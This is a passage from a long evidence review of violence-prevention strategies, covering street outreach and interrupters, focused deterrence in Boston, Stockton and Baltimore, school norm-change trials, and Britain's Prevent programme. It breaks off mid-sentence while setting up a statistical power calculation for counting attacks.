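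One component looked much better. Participants had 65 percent fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, or 2.2 fewer per 100 men. Taken alone, this result had a p-value of 0.05, but testing three outcomes gives three chances of a lucky result, and correcting for that raised the p-value to 0.13. Victimisations were 12 percent lower and arrests for other serious violence were 11 percent higher, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

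Results differed by referral route. Among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and victimisations by 43 percent. The corrected p-values were 0.03 and 0.08, so only the fall in arrests meets the usual 0.05 threshold. Bhatt and colleagues had planned this comparison, which makes the result more credible than one they noticed afterwards.

The outreach workers seem to have known things that were not in the police data. Among men with the same predicted risk, those the workers had referred were more often involved in gun violence later. The workers also left out men they thought were not ready to change. But the benefits appeared only among outreach referrals whom the model also rated as high-risk. The best way to choose participants may therefore be to combine local knowledge with official records.

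READI as a whole looks better when each crime is weighted by its estimated cost to society. With this weighting, Bhatt and colleagues estimated savings of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, at least four times what the programme cost. The estimate depends heavily on a small number of shootings, because each is assigned such a high cost.

Grewal and colleagues think the therapy may have been essential, because earlier job programmes did not reduce violence on their own. The trial could not test this, since it always offered therapy and a job together.

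### Why the results vary

Supporters often blame poor implementation, and many programmes have struggled. Chicago's programme had unstable funding and staffing during its first evaluation, and one of Baltimore's original sites failed so badly that evaluators left it out of their results. New York's annual budget for its programmes grew from $4.8 million to nearly $100 million, yet in 2024 the organisations running them waited an average of 255 days for payment. The Comptroller found that such delays disrupted payroll and threatened services. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice cancelled many of its grants for community violence intervention, which made it harder for local programmes to keep experienced staff.

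But implementation does not predict results very well. StreetSafe carried out its plan thoroughly and showed no benefit, while the poorly implemented project in Trinidad reported the largest fall. Every programme also has some implementation problems, and people tend to look for them after a programme has failed.

Weak comparisons can make a programme look better or worse than it is. One evaluation of Chicago CRED, another outreach programme, found that men who completed it were 73 percent less likely to be arrested for a violent crime than similar men outside it, but found no reduction in participants' risk of being shot. Men who stay for 18 months may already be more determined to change than those who drop out, which could account for much of the difference in arrests. READI's evaluation avoided this problem by randomly assigning offers and comparing everyone who received one with everyone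 who did not.

Chance probably explains much of the disagreement. A precinct with 43 shootings a year would typically vary by six or seven from year to year by chance alone, and feuds make the swings larger. A 14 percent reduction would prevent about six shootings, so a programme with a real effect of that size could appear to succeed in one neighbourhood and fail in another. Avram and colleagues needed 18 years of records from 76 precincts to measure an effect of that size, and most earlier studies covered four areas or fewer.

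Chance is a less convincing explanation for Boston, where 20 gangs received intensive attention for four years and their shootings did not fall relative to those of other gangs. Mediation may work only in some conditions, or it may have less effect on established gang feuds than on quarrels between individuals. Overall, the evidence suggests a modest average reduction in non-fatal shootings, perhaps 15 to 20 percent in New York and Baltimore, but no one has yet shown that interrupters reduce killings. Other cities might not see the same reduction in non-fatal shootings.

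## Does focused deterrence work, and why?

Focused deterrence has a better average record than street mediation. The 2026 review by Braga and colleagues reported average reductions in crime of 23 percent across 50 evaluations and 16 percent in the nine randomised trials. However, most of those trials tested warnings to individuals, whereas the strategy became famous for warning whole gangs. Researchers still don't know which part of the strategy prevents violence.

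### How the procedure works

Boston's Operation Ceasefire set the pattern in 1996, and other cities have since followed roughly the same steps:

1. Police, probation officers and outreach workers pool what they know about recent shootings and work out which groups are behind them.
2. Officials call members of those groups to a meeting, or visit them one at a time.
3. They warn that if anyone in the group shoots someone, the authorities will act against the whole group, as Boston's did with the Vamp Hill Kings.
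4. Outreach workers offer help with jobs, schooling, housing or addiction to anyone who wants to stop.
5. Clergy, bereaved mothers and other residents tell the group that the shootings are wrong, and reject the usual excuses for them.
6. If a group shoots someone anyway, the authorities carry out the threat and make sure the other groups know why.

Boston's officials promised this special response only for violence, and dealt with other crimes as usual. A gang could therefore avoid a crackdown without giving up drug dealing, which made the demand easier to meet. The collective penalty gives members a reason to restrain those who want revenge. It may also reduce fear. In their 2019 review, Braga and colleagues argued that a gang member has less need to shoot first if he knows his enemies face the same rules.

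Some cities now rely much less on group meetings. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) describes how police in Baltimore review shootings every week and sort the people involved into two lists. Police investigate and aim to arrest those suspected of recent shootings. People who seem likely to shoot or be shot next, such as a victim's relatives, usually get a visit from a detective, an outreach worker and a local resident. The programme dealt with 276 people in its first 18 months, and only eight attended a group meeting.

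### The Boston result and its critics

Boston averaged 44 homicides a year among people aged 24 and under from 1991 to 1995. The number dropped sharply after Ceasefire's first meeting with gang members in May 1996. The evaluators, three of whom had directed the project, linked Ceasefire to a 63 percent fall in monthly youth homicides and a 25 percent fall in gun assaults. The results changed little when the evaluators controlled for employment, the size of the youth population and drug arrests. Boston's fall in youth homicide was larger and more abrupt than the changes in most other cities they examined.

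Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005), in *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, were more sceptical. Homicide was falling in much of the country and police officials in many cities were claiming credit, so they compared Boston's trend with those of the 95 largest American cities. Small numbers make such comparisons difficult. Boston had fewer than four youth homicides a month even before Ceasefire, so the end of a few feuds could produce a large percentage fall.

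The original evaluation also could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the rest of the operation. Ceasefire included a drive against gun traffickers at about the same time, and the researchers had no untreated gangs to compare with the treated ones.

Later studies filled part of that gap by comparing gangs directly. *Focused deterrence, strategic management, and effective gun violence prevention* (Braga, MacDonald and colleagues, 2024) cites such evaluations in Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles. In all three cities, targeted gangs committed significantly fewer shootings than untargeted ones.

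### From 24 evaluations to 50

The 2019 review by Braga and colleagues covered 24 quasi-experiments, all but one from the United States. Nineteen reported at least one notable reduction in crime, and none found significant displacement of crime to surrounding areas. Programmes aimed at gangs had the largest effects, followed by those aimed at individual repeat offenders and then those aimed at street drug markets. Studies with stronger designs found smaller effects.

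Brennan, McPherson and colleagues (2026), who were running a large English trial, considered this evidence too weak to call the strategy effective. In *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence*, they objected that none of the 24 studies had randomised anyone or registered its plans in advance, and that most were too small. Cities also tended to start programmes when violence was extreme, and violence often falls from such a peak even without a programme.

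Another problem is that reviews of finished studies mostly cover programmes that survived, because a city that abandons one early may never evaluate its effects. London's Operation Shield had so many difficulties that its evaluators never measured its impact. British authorities have tried focused deterrence more than 25 times, but Brennan and colleagues found only four published evaluations.

The randomised trials in the 2026 review address some of these objections, because they make it hard to attribute the whole effect to poor comparisons. The review can't show how often cities that try the strategy will manage to run it. Braga, its lead author, also helped design Boston's programme and has evaluated several others, so independent replications would be particularly useful.

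### Stockton and Baltimore

Stockton, a Californian city of about 320,000 people, has run focused deterrence three times. Braga, MacDonald and colleagues compared its homicides over 26 years with those of 11 other Californian cities. They estimated that homicides were 33 percent lower than expected in 1998–2002, 49 percent lower in 2006–2008 and 13 percent lower in 2018–2022.

A fall each time the programme operated is more persuasive than a single fall, but the years without it make a poor baseline. Stockton went bankrupt in 2012 and laid off police officers, and its homicide rate set records in 2011 and 2012. The same financial crisis had helped to end the second programme, so some of the estimated effect of focused deterrence may come from having a functioning city government.

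The Stockton study also followed 1,080 gang members who received warnings between 2019 and 2021. Compared with 1,152 gang members who had no link to the programme, their odds of being shot fell by 40 percent and their arrests for violence fell by 37 percent. The researchers had no data on who was in prison. People in prison are very unlikely to be shot or arrested in Stockton, so some of this improvement may reflect imprisonment.

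Baltimore provides the strongest recent evidence for the group version. The programme began in January 2022 in the city's Western police district, where researchers had counted 18 criminal groups with about 615 to 735 members in total. Kapustin and colleagues compared the district with a weighted blend of other parts of Baltimore. They found that 30 percent fewer people were shot or killed over 18 months than expected from this comparison, a reduction of about 71 victims. They found no sign that the violence had moved elsewhere.

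Arrests for serious violence rose by 81 percent while total arrests did not rise detectably, so the police seem to have redirected their effort. Gunfire recorded by acoustic sensors fell by only 9 percent, which chance could explain. This doesn't contradict the fall in victims, because most gunfire hits nobody, but it gives the main result little independent support. Several of the researchers advised the city on the programme under contract, although Kapustin and Chalfin reported no such ties.

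Baltimore's homicide rate fell by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2025, but the programme probably accounts for only part of that fall. Kapustin and colleagues estimated that the rate over those years was about 25 percent below what trends in other large cities would predict. Another method gave a much smaller gap that was not statistically significant. The Western district's improvement would account for only about a fifth of the 25 percent gap. The programme's later expansion may explain some of the rest, but so may other changes in the city.

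### What the randomised trials tested

The Stockton and Baltimore programmes targeted gangs and similar groups. Most of the randomised trials tested a simpler approach of warning individuals and offering them help.

| Place | People or groups assigned by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago area | Young people about to leave detention | 18% fewer arrests, and 43% fewer for violence |
| Sacramento | Prolific offenders | 21% less reoffending in a year, on the border of statistical significance |
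| Melbourne | Frequent offenders | Significantly fewer arrests |
| Thames Valley, England | Under-25s with records of knife crime | No clear change in the number of violent offences, but less harm from crime overall |
| New York State | High-risk people on parole | 15% fewer parole violations, no clear change in arrests |
| West Midlands, England | Organised crime groups | Members 35% less likely to be arrested |

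Kapustin and colleagues identified only one randomised evaluation of a group-based programme, the West Midlands study. They doubted that it could reveal much about American gun violence, because the groups and the setting were so different.

Warning individuals could have less effect than warning groups. If officials persuade one member of a gang to stop shooting, his friends may carry on the feud and draw him back in. A trial that randomises individuals rather than groups can also underestimate the benefit, because a warned man may restrain friends in the control group. Both problems could help explain why the randomised trials found a smaller average effect.

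New York's trial is the clearest test of whether a low-cost warning deters crime. *Can Crime Be Deterred at Low Cost?* (Aboaba, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) studied people on parole who had a violent felony conviction or a firearm arrest. Those assigned to the programme attended a group meeting where officials explained the penalties for reoffending and offered community services. Parole violations fell by 15 percent, but arrests did not fall notably and there was no benefit to the wider community. The researchers also randomised neighbourhoods in New York City and found no difference in crime rates, though there were too few neighbourhoods to rule out a moderate effect.

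An earlier version of the study attributed the fall in violations mainly to fewer people absconding from supervision. Parole officers are likely to notice when someone disappears, while most crimes never lead to an arrest. The meeting may therefore have worked only where punishment was already fairly certain.

### The English trial

The largest trial so far covers Leicester, Manchester, Nottingham, Coventry and Wolverhampton. By August 2025 it had randomly assigned 2,976 people, aged 14 and over, who had been involved in group violence or were at high risk of it. Staff met each person in the programme group, warned them of the consequences of further offending and offered them three to six months with a support worker. Anyone who kept offending could face action from the police and other agencies.

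The April 2026 interim report covers delivery but not results. Brennan and colleagues reported that 73 percent of the programme group received the intervention. Of those 1,077 people, 29 percent accepted support. Projects led by local violence reduction units, which coordinate public services, persuaded more people to accept help but gave the warnings less consistently. Police-led projects put more emphasis on compliance. Long court delays made threats of punishment harder to communicate, though enforcement improved over time.

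The researchers designed the trial to detect a 20 percent fall in violent offences across everyone assigned to the programme. More than a quarter of those people never received it, so an overall fall of that size would require violence to fall by about 27 percent among those who did. The trial could easily miss a true effect equal to the 16 percent average in earlier trials. A null result would make very large benefits from this version unlikely, but it would not show that the approach is useless.

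No outcome results had appeared by December 2026. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence* page listed outcome data collection for August 2026 and the final report for late 2027.

### Which part prevents violence?

In deterrence theory, people respond to how certain, severe and swift they expect punishment to be, so a penalty that may come years later usually deters them less. Their beliefs matter more than the true odds, which they may not know.

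In Baltimore's Western district, Kapustin and colleagues estimated that the programme raised arrests from 7.6 to 10.4 per 100 reported violent crimes. Residents would struggle to notice such a small change on their own, but they learn of it immediately when a detective visits, and the visit may make it seem larger than it is.

Interviews suggest that some people responded to the warnings. One man stopped visiting the shop near his home, and another avoided a street where he had spent much of his time. But the researchers interviewed only 24 people, all of whom were using the programme's services, so they did not hear from anyone who had ignored the warning and refused help. Arrest records could not show whether the warnings worked either, because so few of the warned people would normally be arrested in a given quarter that the study could not have detected even a complete stop in arrests.

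Kapustin and colleagues tried to estimate how much arrests and services had contributed. The programme arrested 110 people. If half of them were off the streets for the whole period and each had a 13 percent chance of being shot, their absence would have prevented about seven shootings. Another 90 people accepted services. If services reduced their victimisation by 43 percent, the fall Bhatt and colleagues found among READI Chicago's outreach referrals, that would have prevented four or five more. That leaves about 60 of the 71 averted victims unexplained, which Kapustin and colleagues considered consistent with deterrence and with effects that spread through networks.

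The unexplained share is weak evidence for deterrence because the calculation leaves out the shootings that the arrested people would have committed. In March 2022 prosecutors indicted 11 people from a group based in the Poe Homes housing development, which police suspected of at least 13 shootings in 18 months. If the group would otherwise have continued at that rate, stopping it could have prevented more shootings than Kapustin and colleagues attributed to all 110 arrests. Studies in New York and Philadelphia also found that shootings fell substantially after mass gang arrests, even though these were made without warnings or services. But most people arrested in Baltimore appear to have been released within three months.

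The effect of pressure within the group is even harder to isolate. Gang programmes show the largest effects, which fits the idea that members restrain each other, but they also operate where violence is worst and enforcement is heaviest. In Stockton, unwarned members of allied or rival gangs seemed less likely to be shot afterwards, but this finding was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. It could also arise without peer pressure, since a gang's rivals are safer when it stops shooting. Baltimore's result suggests that the group meeting is not essential, although the city directed many of its arrests at groups.

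People may accept a warning more readily if officials treat them fairly, by explaining it respectfully and offering real help. All the people interviewed in Baltimore still distrusted the police, but one said he listened because an older man from his neighbourhood had vouched for the visitors. Stockton's third programme put more emphasis on fairness and had the smallest effect on homicides. This is weak evidence against fairness, because the pandemic arrived and the number of people reached each year fell by more than half. None of these studies randomly varied how respectfully officials delivered the same threat.

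Services probably explain only a small part of the effect, because most people do not use them. About a third of Baltimore's participants accepted help, and only 192 of the 1,080 people warned in Stockton used its services. Offering services may still help indirectly if it makes the warning seem fairer. To find out, researchers would need to compare programmes with and without each component, but none of the major evaluations has done so.

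### What the method presupposes

Focused deterrence needs known groups, repeated offending, a way to attribute each attack and a response authorities can carry out. Boston and Baltimore had all four to some degree, which limits how far their results apply to settings without them.

Officials have to know whom to warn before the next attack. In both cities they already knew the main groups, partly through police intelligence.

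Repeated offending lets the authorities respond to one attack, threaten to do the same after the next, and show other groups what happened. If someone plans a single catastrophic attack, there may be no earlier offence to punish, and a response afterwards comes too late for the victims. A threat might still deter him, but the authorities would have no recent example to make it credible, and it would have little effect if he expected to die.

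Focused deterrence can work with less exact attribution than a criminal conviction requires. If police know which gang carried out a shooting, they can enforce drug laws and probation terms against its members without proving who fired. This is one reason the strategy can work where most violent crimes go unsolved, but it also means some people face a crackdown because of what their friends did. Police still need to identify the right group, because if they punish a gang that has stopped shooting, it has no reason to comply.

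A credible response requires leverage and persistence. Drug and probation cases let the authorities act quickly, without waiting for a murder trial. But agencies often fail to keep working together for the years required. Boston's original programme ended after key people changed jobs and its partners fell out. Baltimore abandoned two earlier attempts, despite promising early results, before starting its current one.

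## Does changing norms change violent behaviour?

Campaigns can change what people believe about their peers, and in some schools they seem to have reduced bullying and fights. Nobody has shown that changing norms reduced shootings. The question matters because norm change could be less intrusive than focused deterrence or violence interruption, since a poster or a march can reach a whole neighbourhood without anyone needing to know who in it is dangerous.

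### Attitudes, norms and conduct

People base their behaviour partly on what they think others do and approve of, but they often have to guess and can guess wrong. In *Norms and Harassment in a Social Network*, Goin describes how this happens in American high schools. Many students privately dislike harassment but do not confront the harassers or defend the victims, and their classmates take this silence for acceptance. If that is right, a campaign could work without changing anyone's private opinion, by showing students that others also dislike harassment.

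A man's attitude to a shooting is his own view of whether it would be right. The perceived norm is his belief about what his friends would do or think, and his conduct is whether he shoots. One can change without the others. Martin Torres, for example, held back from revenge but remained ashamed of holding back.

Elizabeth Levy Paluck and Hana Shepherd separated attitudes from norms in an experiment with 291 students at a Connecticut high school. They used a friendship survey to find influential students, then randomly chose some of them to speak and perform at school assemblies about harassment. Goin reports that students with more ties to the chosen group came to see harassment as less acceptable at their school and harassed others less, though their personal beliefs about harassment did not change. The experiment covered only one school, but the result fits the idea that people act on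 what they think others accept.

### Surveys in Baltimore and New York

The evidence on gun violence comes mainly from surveys of young men. In *Changes in Attitudes toward Guns and Shootings* (2016), Milam, Buggs and colleagues studied Park Heights, a Baltimore neighbourhood where Safe Streets began work in 2013, and a similar neighbourhood in the city's southwest. Interviewers approached men aged 18 to 24 on the street. Across the two areas, 625 completed an anonymous questionnaire before the programme started and 702 completed one a year after it began.

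The questionnaire described five situations that often lead to shootings, such as meeting a man who had beaten up your brother. For each one, respondents said whether it would be right to threaten the other person with a gun, right to shoot them, or better to settle the matter peacefully, and what most of their friends would think. Answers improved significantly on 13 of the 30 questions in Park Heights and on 4 in the comparison area. The share of Park Heights men who thought it right to shoot the brother's attacker fell from 16.8 to 7.3 percent, compared with a fall from 12.1 to 11.3 percent in the comparison area.

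Private attitudes changed more than perceived norms. In Park Heights, answers improved on 9 of the 15 questions about respondents' own views, compared with 4 of the 15 about their friends' views. Most of the improvement was in answers about threats and peaceful alternatives. Significantly fewer respondents thought it right to shoot the brother's attacker, but there was no significant drop for the other four men.

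Surveys in New York found a similar pattern. *The Effects of Cure Violence in the South Bronx* (Delgado, Alsabahi and colleagues, 2017) compared two neighbourhoods that had programmes with two that did not, using annual surveys of men aged 18 to 30 from 2014 to 2016. The South Bronx samples had 200 men in 2014 and 196 in 2015 (JohnJayREC, *Perceptions of Violence in the South Bronx*, 2015). Respondents said whether they would use violence in 17 hypothetical conflicts. Willingness to use violence in serious disputes fell by 33 percent in the programme areas and 12 percent in the others. In petty disputes, it fell by 20 percent in the programme areas and did not fall significantly in the others.

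*Young Men in Neighborhoods with Cure Violence Programs Adopt Attitudes Less Supportive* (Delgado, Alsabahi and Butts, 2017) reported a smaller change in a separate analysis of eight neighbourhoods, four of them with programmes. It found that willingness to use violence fell by 14 percent in the programme areas and did not change significantly in the others.

Gun violence also fell in the South Bronx programme area, from 35 shooting victims in the four years before the programme opened to 13 in the four years after. The programme mediated disputes and referred people to services as well, so these figures can't show whether changing norms prevented those shootings. The drop in shootings could also have changed the norms, because a man who hears less gunfire may feel less need to be ready for violence himself.

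The comparisons have other weaknesses. The New York surveys began after the two programmes had opened, so they had no true baseline. Support for violence was also higher in the programme areas at the first survey, so it had more room to fall there. The Baltimore study used a new sample of men for each survey. The share of Park Heights respondents who had ever been shot at rose from 32 to 43 percent between the two surveys, so either the second group had led more dangerous lives or violence had continued. Men in the comparison area were also about as likely as those in Park Heights to say that a Safe Streets worker had helped them settle a dispute.

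All these surveys asked about imagined disputes, and men who had seen "stop shooting" posters for a year would know which answers the programme's staff wanted. Their answers may still be informative, because Milam's earlier work on the Baltimore questionnaire found that attitudes predicted who had been arrested or shot. But men may also come to accept violence because they live with it, so this link does not show that changing their attitudes would make them safer.

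### The New Jersey schools trial

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020), which reports a randomised trial of a programme called Roots in 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 students. All 56 schools had volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose 28 to receive the programme during the 2012–13 school year.

At the start of the year, every student named up to ten schoolmates they had recently chosen to spend time with. The researchers called the most-named 10 percent in each school "social referents", because other students might look to their behaviour to judge what was normal. In each programme school, the researchers picked a group to represent the student body and invited a random half, about 26 students, to take part. The proportion of social referents among those invited varied by chance.

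A trained research assistant met each group every two weeks. The students decided which kinds of conflict were a problem at their school and wrote slogans about them. According to Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016), the students put up signed posters so everyone could see who supported the campaign. They gave an orange wristband to anyone they saw helping another student or stepping into a conflict. Each school also held a one-day festival with giveaways and a petition. More than half of the invited students attended the meetings regularly.

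Schools with the programme recorded fewer disciplinary incidents involving conflict between students. The first published estimate was a 30 percent reduction, but the researchers had divided an effect adjusted for background differences by an unadjusted average. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018) lowered the estimate to 25 percent in *Correction* and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. Chance therefore remains a plausible explanation for the main result.

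The reduction was larger in schools where social referents made up more of the group. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Changing climates of conflict*, it was 60 percent when they made up a fifth of the group. That estimate is probably imprecise because it depends on differences among at most 28 schools.

Well-connected students plausibly matter because their behaviour is, as Shepherd (2015) described it, a strong cue to what is typical and desirable in a group. Teachers would not always have chosen these students, and Paluck said some were "right smack in the center of student conflicts". If a student known for fighting starts to oppose it, his classmates may learn more about what is changing than they would from someone who has never fought. Cure Violence hires former gang members partly for the same reason.

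The trial also measured perceived norms by having students estimate how many schoolmates took part in various kinds of conflict and how many thought it desirable, according to CNN (2016). Students with ties to participating social referents came to see conflict as less acceptable at their school, but they were not involved in significantly fewer conflicts than other students.

A later reanalysis found the same gap between norms and conduct. Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions*, estimated that inviting a student to join the programme made them 14 percentage points more likely to wear an anti-conflict wristband and 7 points more likely to talk about conflict, but made no difference to the number of conflicts they were involved in. Comparing invited and uninvited students could miss a benefit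 shared by the whole school, because both groups would improve. But the reanalysis also found no fall in conflicts when more social referents took part, which weakens the case that these students changed how others behaved.

### Later trials, and how a campaign can backfire

Researchers have since tried the New Jersey method in Indonesia. *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia* (Bowes, Aryani and colleagues, 2019) describes two pilots. The first, in South Sulawesi, covered four schools without random assignment. Bullying there fell by 29 percent, according to *Grassroots* (Taylor, Hardman and colleagues, 2024). In the second, a randomised trial of 5,517 students at eight schools in Central Java, bullying rose in both the programme and comparison schools. The programme may have made students more willing to report bullying, but that would not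 explain the rise in the comparison schools, which had not yet received it. Eight schools are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Related programmes have done better. Taylor and colleagues cite one in England and Wales that recruited influential pupils to campaign against smoking and reduced regular smoking among 12- and 13-year-olds by 22 percent. In a British trial, KiVa, an anti-bullying programme that encourages bystanders to object, made children 13 percent less likely to report being bullied, according to Education Business' *Anti-bullying programme trial deemed a success*. A version of the New Jersey programme is now being tested in England and Wales. *Grassroots Efficacy Trial* (Taylor, Hardman and Riordan, 2024) describes a planned trial of 100 schools and 60,000 pupils, with attendance as the main outcome and bullying as a secondary one. The report on attendance is due in spring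 2027, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Grassroots* page.

A campaign can also make things worse if it leaves people thinking that bad behaviour is common. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, which tested the underlying mechanism in a laboratory game, reports that participants became more antisocial after learning about the choices of a very antisocial player, and more generous after learning about a very generous one. This happened whether the example came from a group, one person or a computer, although the computer mainly influenced people who tended to obey authority. The researchers' tests favoured norm learning as the explanation.

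This creates a problem for anyone who campaigns against violence. Residents who see a march after every shooting learn that their neighbours disapprove, but they are also reminded how often people get shot. A young man could reasonably conclude that he needs a gun. The Baltimore and New York surveys could not separate these two effects, so it is unclear whether marches have ever backfired in this way. Roots avoided some of the risk by publicly rewarding students for good behaviour, which made that behaviour look more common.

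### Who has to change first

Norm change seems most likely to work within a group whose members know each other and care what the others think. In the Connecticut experiment, clique leaders changed their close friends' view of the norm more than widely known students did. Students with ties to clique leaders were also more likely to defend a classmate against harassment, while ties to widely known students mostly led people to buy wristbands. A famous messenger may therefore spread a slogan without changing much else. Influence through close ties seems more plausible among biologists who share a laboratory than among young hackers who each see an advert alone.

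People also need to see the new behaviour. Smoking and schoolyard fights happen in front of others, so pupils can notice when these become less common. People usually do not learn of a decision not to take revenge unless someone talks about it, and the man who made it may not want it discussed.

He has good reasons to keep quiet, because the first person to abandon a violent norm can suffer for it. Milam and colleagues cite research in which young men in violent neighbourhoods believed that if they failed to retaliate, they could lose their status and even their safety. Someone in that position needs a reason for not retaliating that his friends will respect. Torres had such a reason in his brother's wishes. A truce that binds both sides would also help, since changing one man's mind does not protect him from his enemies.

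Once a norm has changed, people's reactions to those who break it may help maintain it. *The source of punishment matters* describes an experiment in which participants saw someone punished for sharing money unfairly. Participants who saw an uninvolved person impose the punishment came to believe that people generally share more, and shared more themselves, than those who saw the victim impose it. Disapproval from neighbours might similarly discourage a shooting more than revenge by the victim's friends would, but a game played for small sums is weak evidence for that.

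Some people will not care what their neighbours think. A year after Safe Streets started in Park Heights, 7.3 percent of the men surveyed still thought it would be right to shoot a man who had beaten up their brother. A neighbourhood with dozens of shootings a year would benefit greatly if that share halved, even though the remaining men could still get guns. Where one person could kill thousands, the few who reject the norm matter far more than the average attitude. A stronger norm might lead such a person's friends to refuse him help or to warn someone, but only if they find out what he is planning.

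## Have these methods prevented extremist violence?

In Britain and several other countries, someone who learns that a friend is planning an attack can report it to a prevention programme, which offers the friend help. Britain's programme has probably turned some people away from terrorism, but researchers have not shown that it, or any similar programme, reduces the number of attacks.

### From disease control to counter-extremism

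Public-health workers distinguish between prevention for everyone, for people at raised risk and for people who are already ill. Counter-extremism programmes follow the same pattern. Broad resilience work, such as school lessons about propaganda, is for the whole population. In case management, several agencies assess a person who has worried someone, agree on a plan and follow the person's progress. Exit programmes help people leave a movement they have already joined.

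Britain's programme, Prevent, began in 2003 and works at all three levels. Its staff try to limit the reach of terrorist propaganda, run an early-intervention scheme called Channel, and mentor people who have already been involved in terrorism. David Anderson, a lawyer who served as Prevent's interim commissioner, reviewed it after two attacks by people it had dealt with. In *Lessons for Prevent* (2025), he put the programme's share of the country's counter-terrorism budget at about 3 percent.

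Prevent works much more closely with the police than violence interrupters do. Schools, hospitals, councils and prisons have a legal duty to help stop people being drawn into terrorism, and they send their concerns to the police. Critics argue that this duty makes people afraid to speak freely. Unlike the credible messengers of street programmes, many Prevent mentors are former police officers, teachers or social workers, and panels usually choose them for their knowledge of ideology or theology.

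The US equivalent is the Center for Prevention Programs and Partnerships (CP3), a Department of Homeland Security office that funded local projects and described its approach as based on public health. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that CP3's staff had shrunk from about 80 to fewer than 20.

### One referral, step by step

Suppose a teacher hears a 15-year-old boy praising a massacre. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) and Anderson's review describe what should happen next:

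1. The teacher discusses the concern with the person responsible for safeguarding at the school. If they are still worried, they send the police a referral form.
2. A police intelligence unit checks its records, partly to see whether the boy is already under investigation.
3. A specialist officer assesses whether he is susceptible to radicalisation. Guidance tells officers to continue if they reasonably suspect a relevant concern, "however minor".
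4. The officer gathers information from other agencies and decides, with a supervisor, whether to send the case to a Channel panel.
5. The panel, which the local council chairs, decides whether to adopt the case and what help to offer. Its members can include police, teachers, social workers and health staff.
6. A parent or guardian must consent before the boy receives support. This could be mental-health care, help with schooling, or a mentor, who would normally see him at least four to six times.
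7. The panel closes the case when it thinks the risk has fallen far enough, then reviews his progress after six and twelve months.

If his parents refuse, the police can manage the risk through a separate partnership with other agencies, but they cannot force him to accept a mentor.

The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) records 8,778 referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, 80 percent of which ended before reaching a panel. Panels adopted 1,472 cases. The person or a parent consented to support in 767 of these, or 55 percent of those with a recorded answer. About one referral in eleven therefore led to support with consent.

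Numbers have since risen further. Panels adopted 1,810 cases in the year to September 2025, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*.

### What the evaluations can show

The most thorough reviews of this kind of work come from the Campbell Collaboration. Lewis and Marsden (2025) summarised one of them in *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* and concluded that the effectiveness of case management tools and approaches "remains poorly understood". They found more evidence about what helps staff do the work, including trust, expertise and good links between the stages of a case. The full review, *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation*, also drew on research into other kinds of violence. An earlier Campbell review by Mazerolle and colleagues (2021) examined programmes in which police work with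 other agencies, and found too few sound evaluations to judge whether the programmes reduce radicalisation.

The programmes may work despite the lack of evidence. Anderson noted that nobody can identify the people who would have become terrorists without Prevent, while everyone hears about an attacker it failed to stop. He considered it "beyond dispute" that Channel can divert some people, and his team checked four apparent successes against official files or with the mentors involved. These cases make the claim plausible, but measuring how often Channel succeeds would require a comparison with similar people who received no help. Withholding help from someone who might be dangerous raises ethical problems. An independent national evaluation of Channel was under way in July 2025.

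The Home Office reports that 949 of the 1,123 adopted cases that had closed, or 85 percent, ended with "no further radicalisation concerns". But the officials handling each case make that judgement, and the figure includes people whom a panel adopted only to find out whether there was a problem.

At least 93 of the 949 apparent successes had also refused support. The published figures show 616 refusals among the adopted cases. Of those cases, 174 closed because the person withdrew or the panel withdrew them, and 349 were still open. Even if everyone in those two groups had refused, they would account for only 523 refusals, so the other 93 must be among the apparent successes. The true number could be much higher.

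Ali Harbi Ali's case shows that a failure can take years to become apparent. His London school referred him in 2014, and a Channel panel adopted his case. He met a mentor once and concealed what he believed. The police had commissioned more sessions, but these never took place. Anderson did not assume that more mentoring would have changed Ali's mind. Ali bought a knife in 2016 and used it to murder the MP Sir David Amess in October 2021. A study that followed him for five years after his referral would have recorded no attack. Anderson thought two or three years was too short to judge Prevent.

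Exit programmes are also difficult to evaluate because people who ask for help leaving a movement may already be leaving. EXIT-Deutschland, a German organisation founded in 2000, reports that few of its clients return to extremism, but some would probably have left without its help. Participants can also deceive their mentors. Usman Khan, a convicted terrorist, had taken part in Britain's exit programme before he killed two people at a conference in London in 2019.

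### Clicks and attitudes

The Redirect Method is a broader form of prevention that doesn't require anyone to report a person by name. Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, developed it with several partners. When someone searched for phrases associated with Islamic State, an advert appeared beside the results. The advert linked to existing videos that undermined the group's claims, including testimony from people who had left. An eight-week pilot reached about 320,000 people, who watched half a million minutes of video, or about a minute and a half each.

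In *Assessing Outcomes of Online Campaigns Countering Violent Extremism*, Helmus and Klein (2018), of the research organisation RAND, examined a later American version. People clicked on about 3 percent of the adverts shown with jihadist searches and about 2 percent of those shown with far-right searches. These rates are respectable for online advertising, but the data could not show whether anyone changed their mind. Some of those who clicked may have been students or journalists.

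A search company could get better evidence by randomly withholding the adverts from some users and comparing what the two groups searched for later. A chatbot developer could run a similar test. Either test would show whether the message reduced interest in extremist material, but not whether it prevented an attack.

Even a real change in attitudes may have little effect on violence. Anderson noted that many people hold hateful or anti-democratic beliefs but would never hurt anyone because of them. A campaign could persuade thousands of such people without reaching the few who are willing to kill. The New Jersey schools trial found a similar gap between norms and conduct.

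### Why counting attacks rarely works

Suppose a country divides its regions at random into two equal groups and runs a prevention programme in one of them. The programme really does cut attacks by 20 percent. Researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this, using a test that would give a false alarm only 5 percent of the time if the programme did nothing. If attacks happen independently of one another, the number they need to observe in the regions without the programme is roughly:

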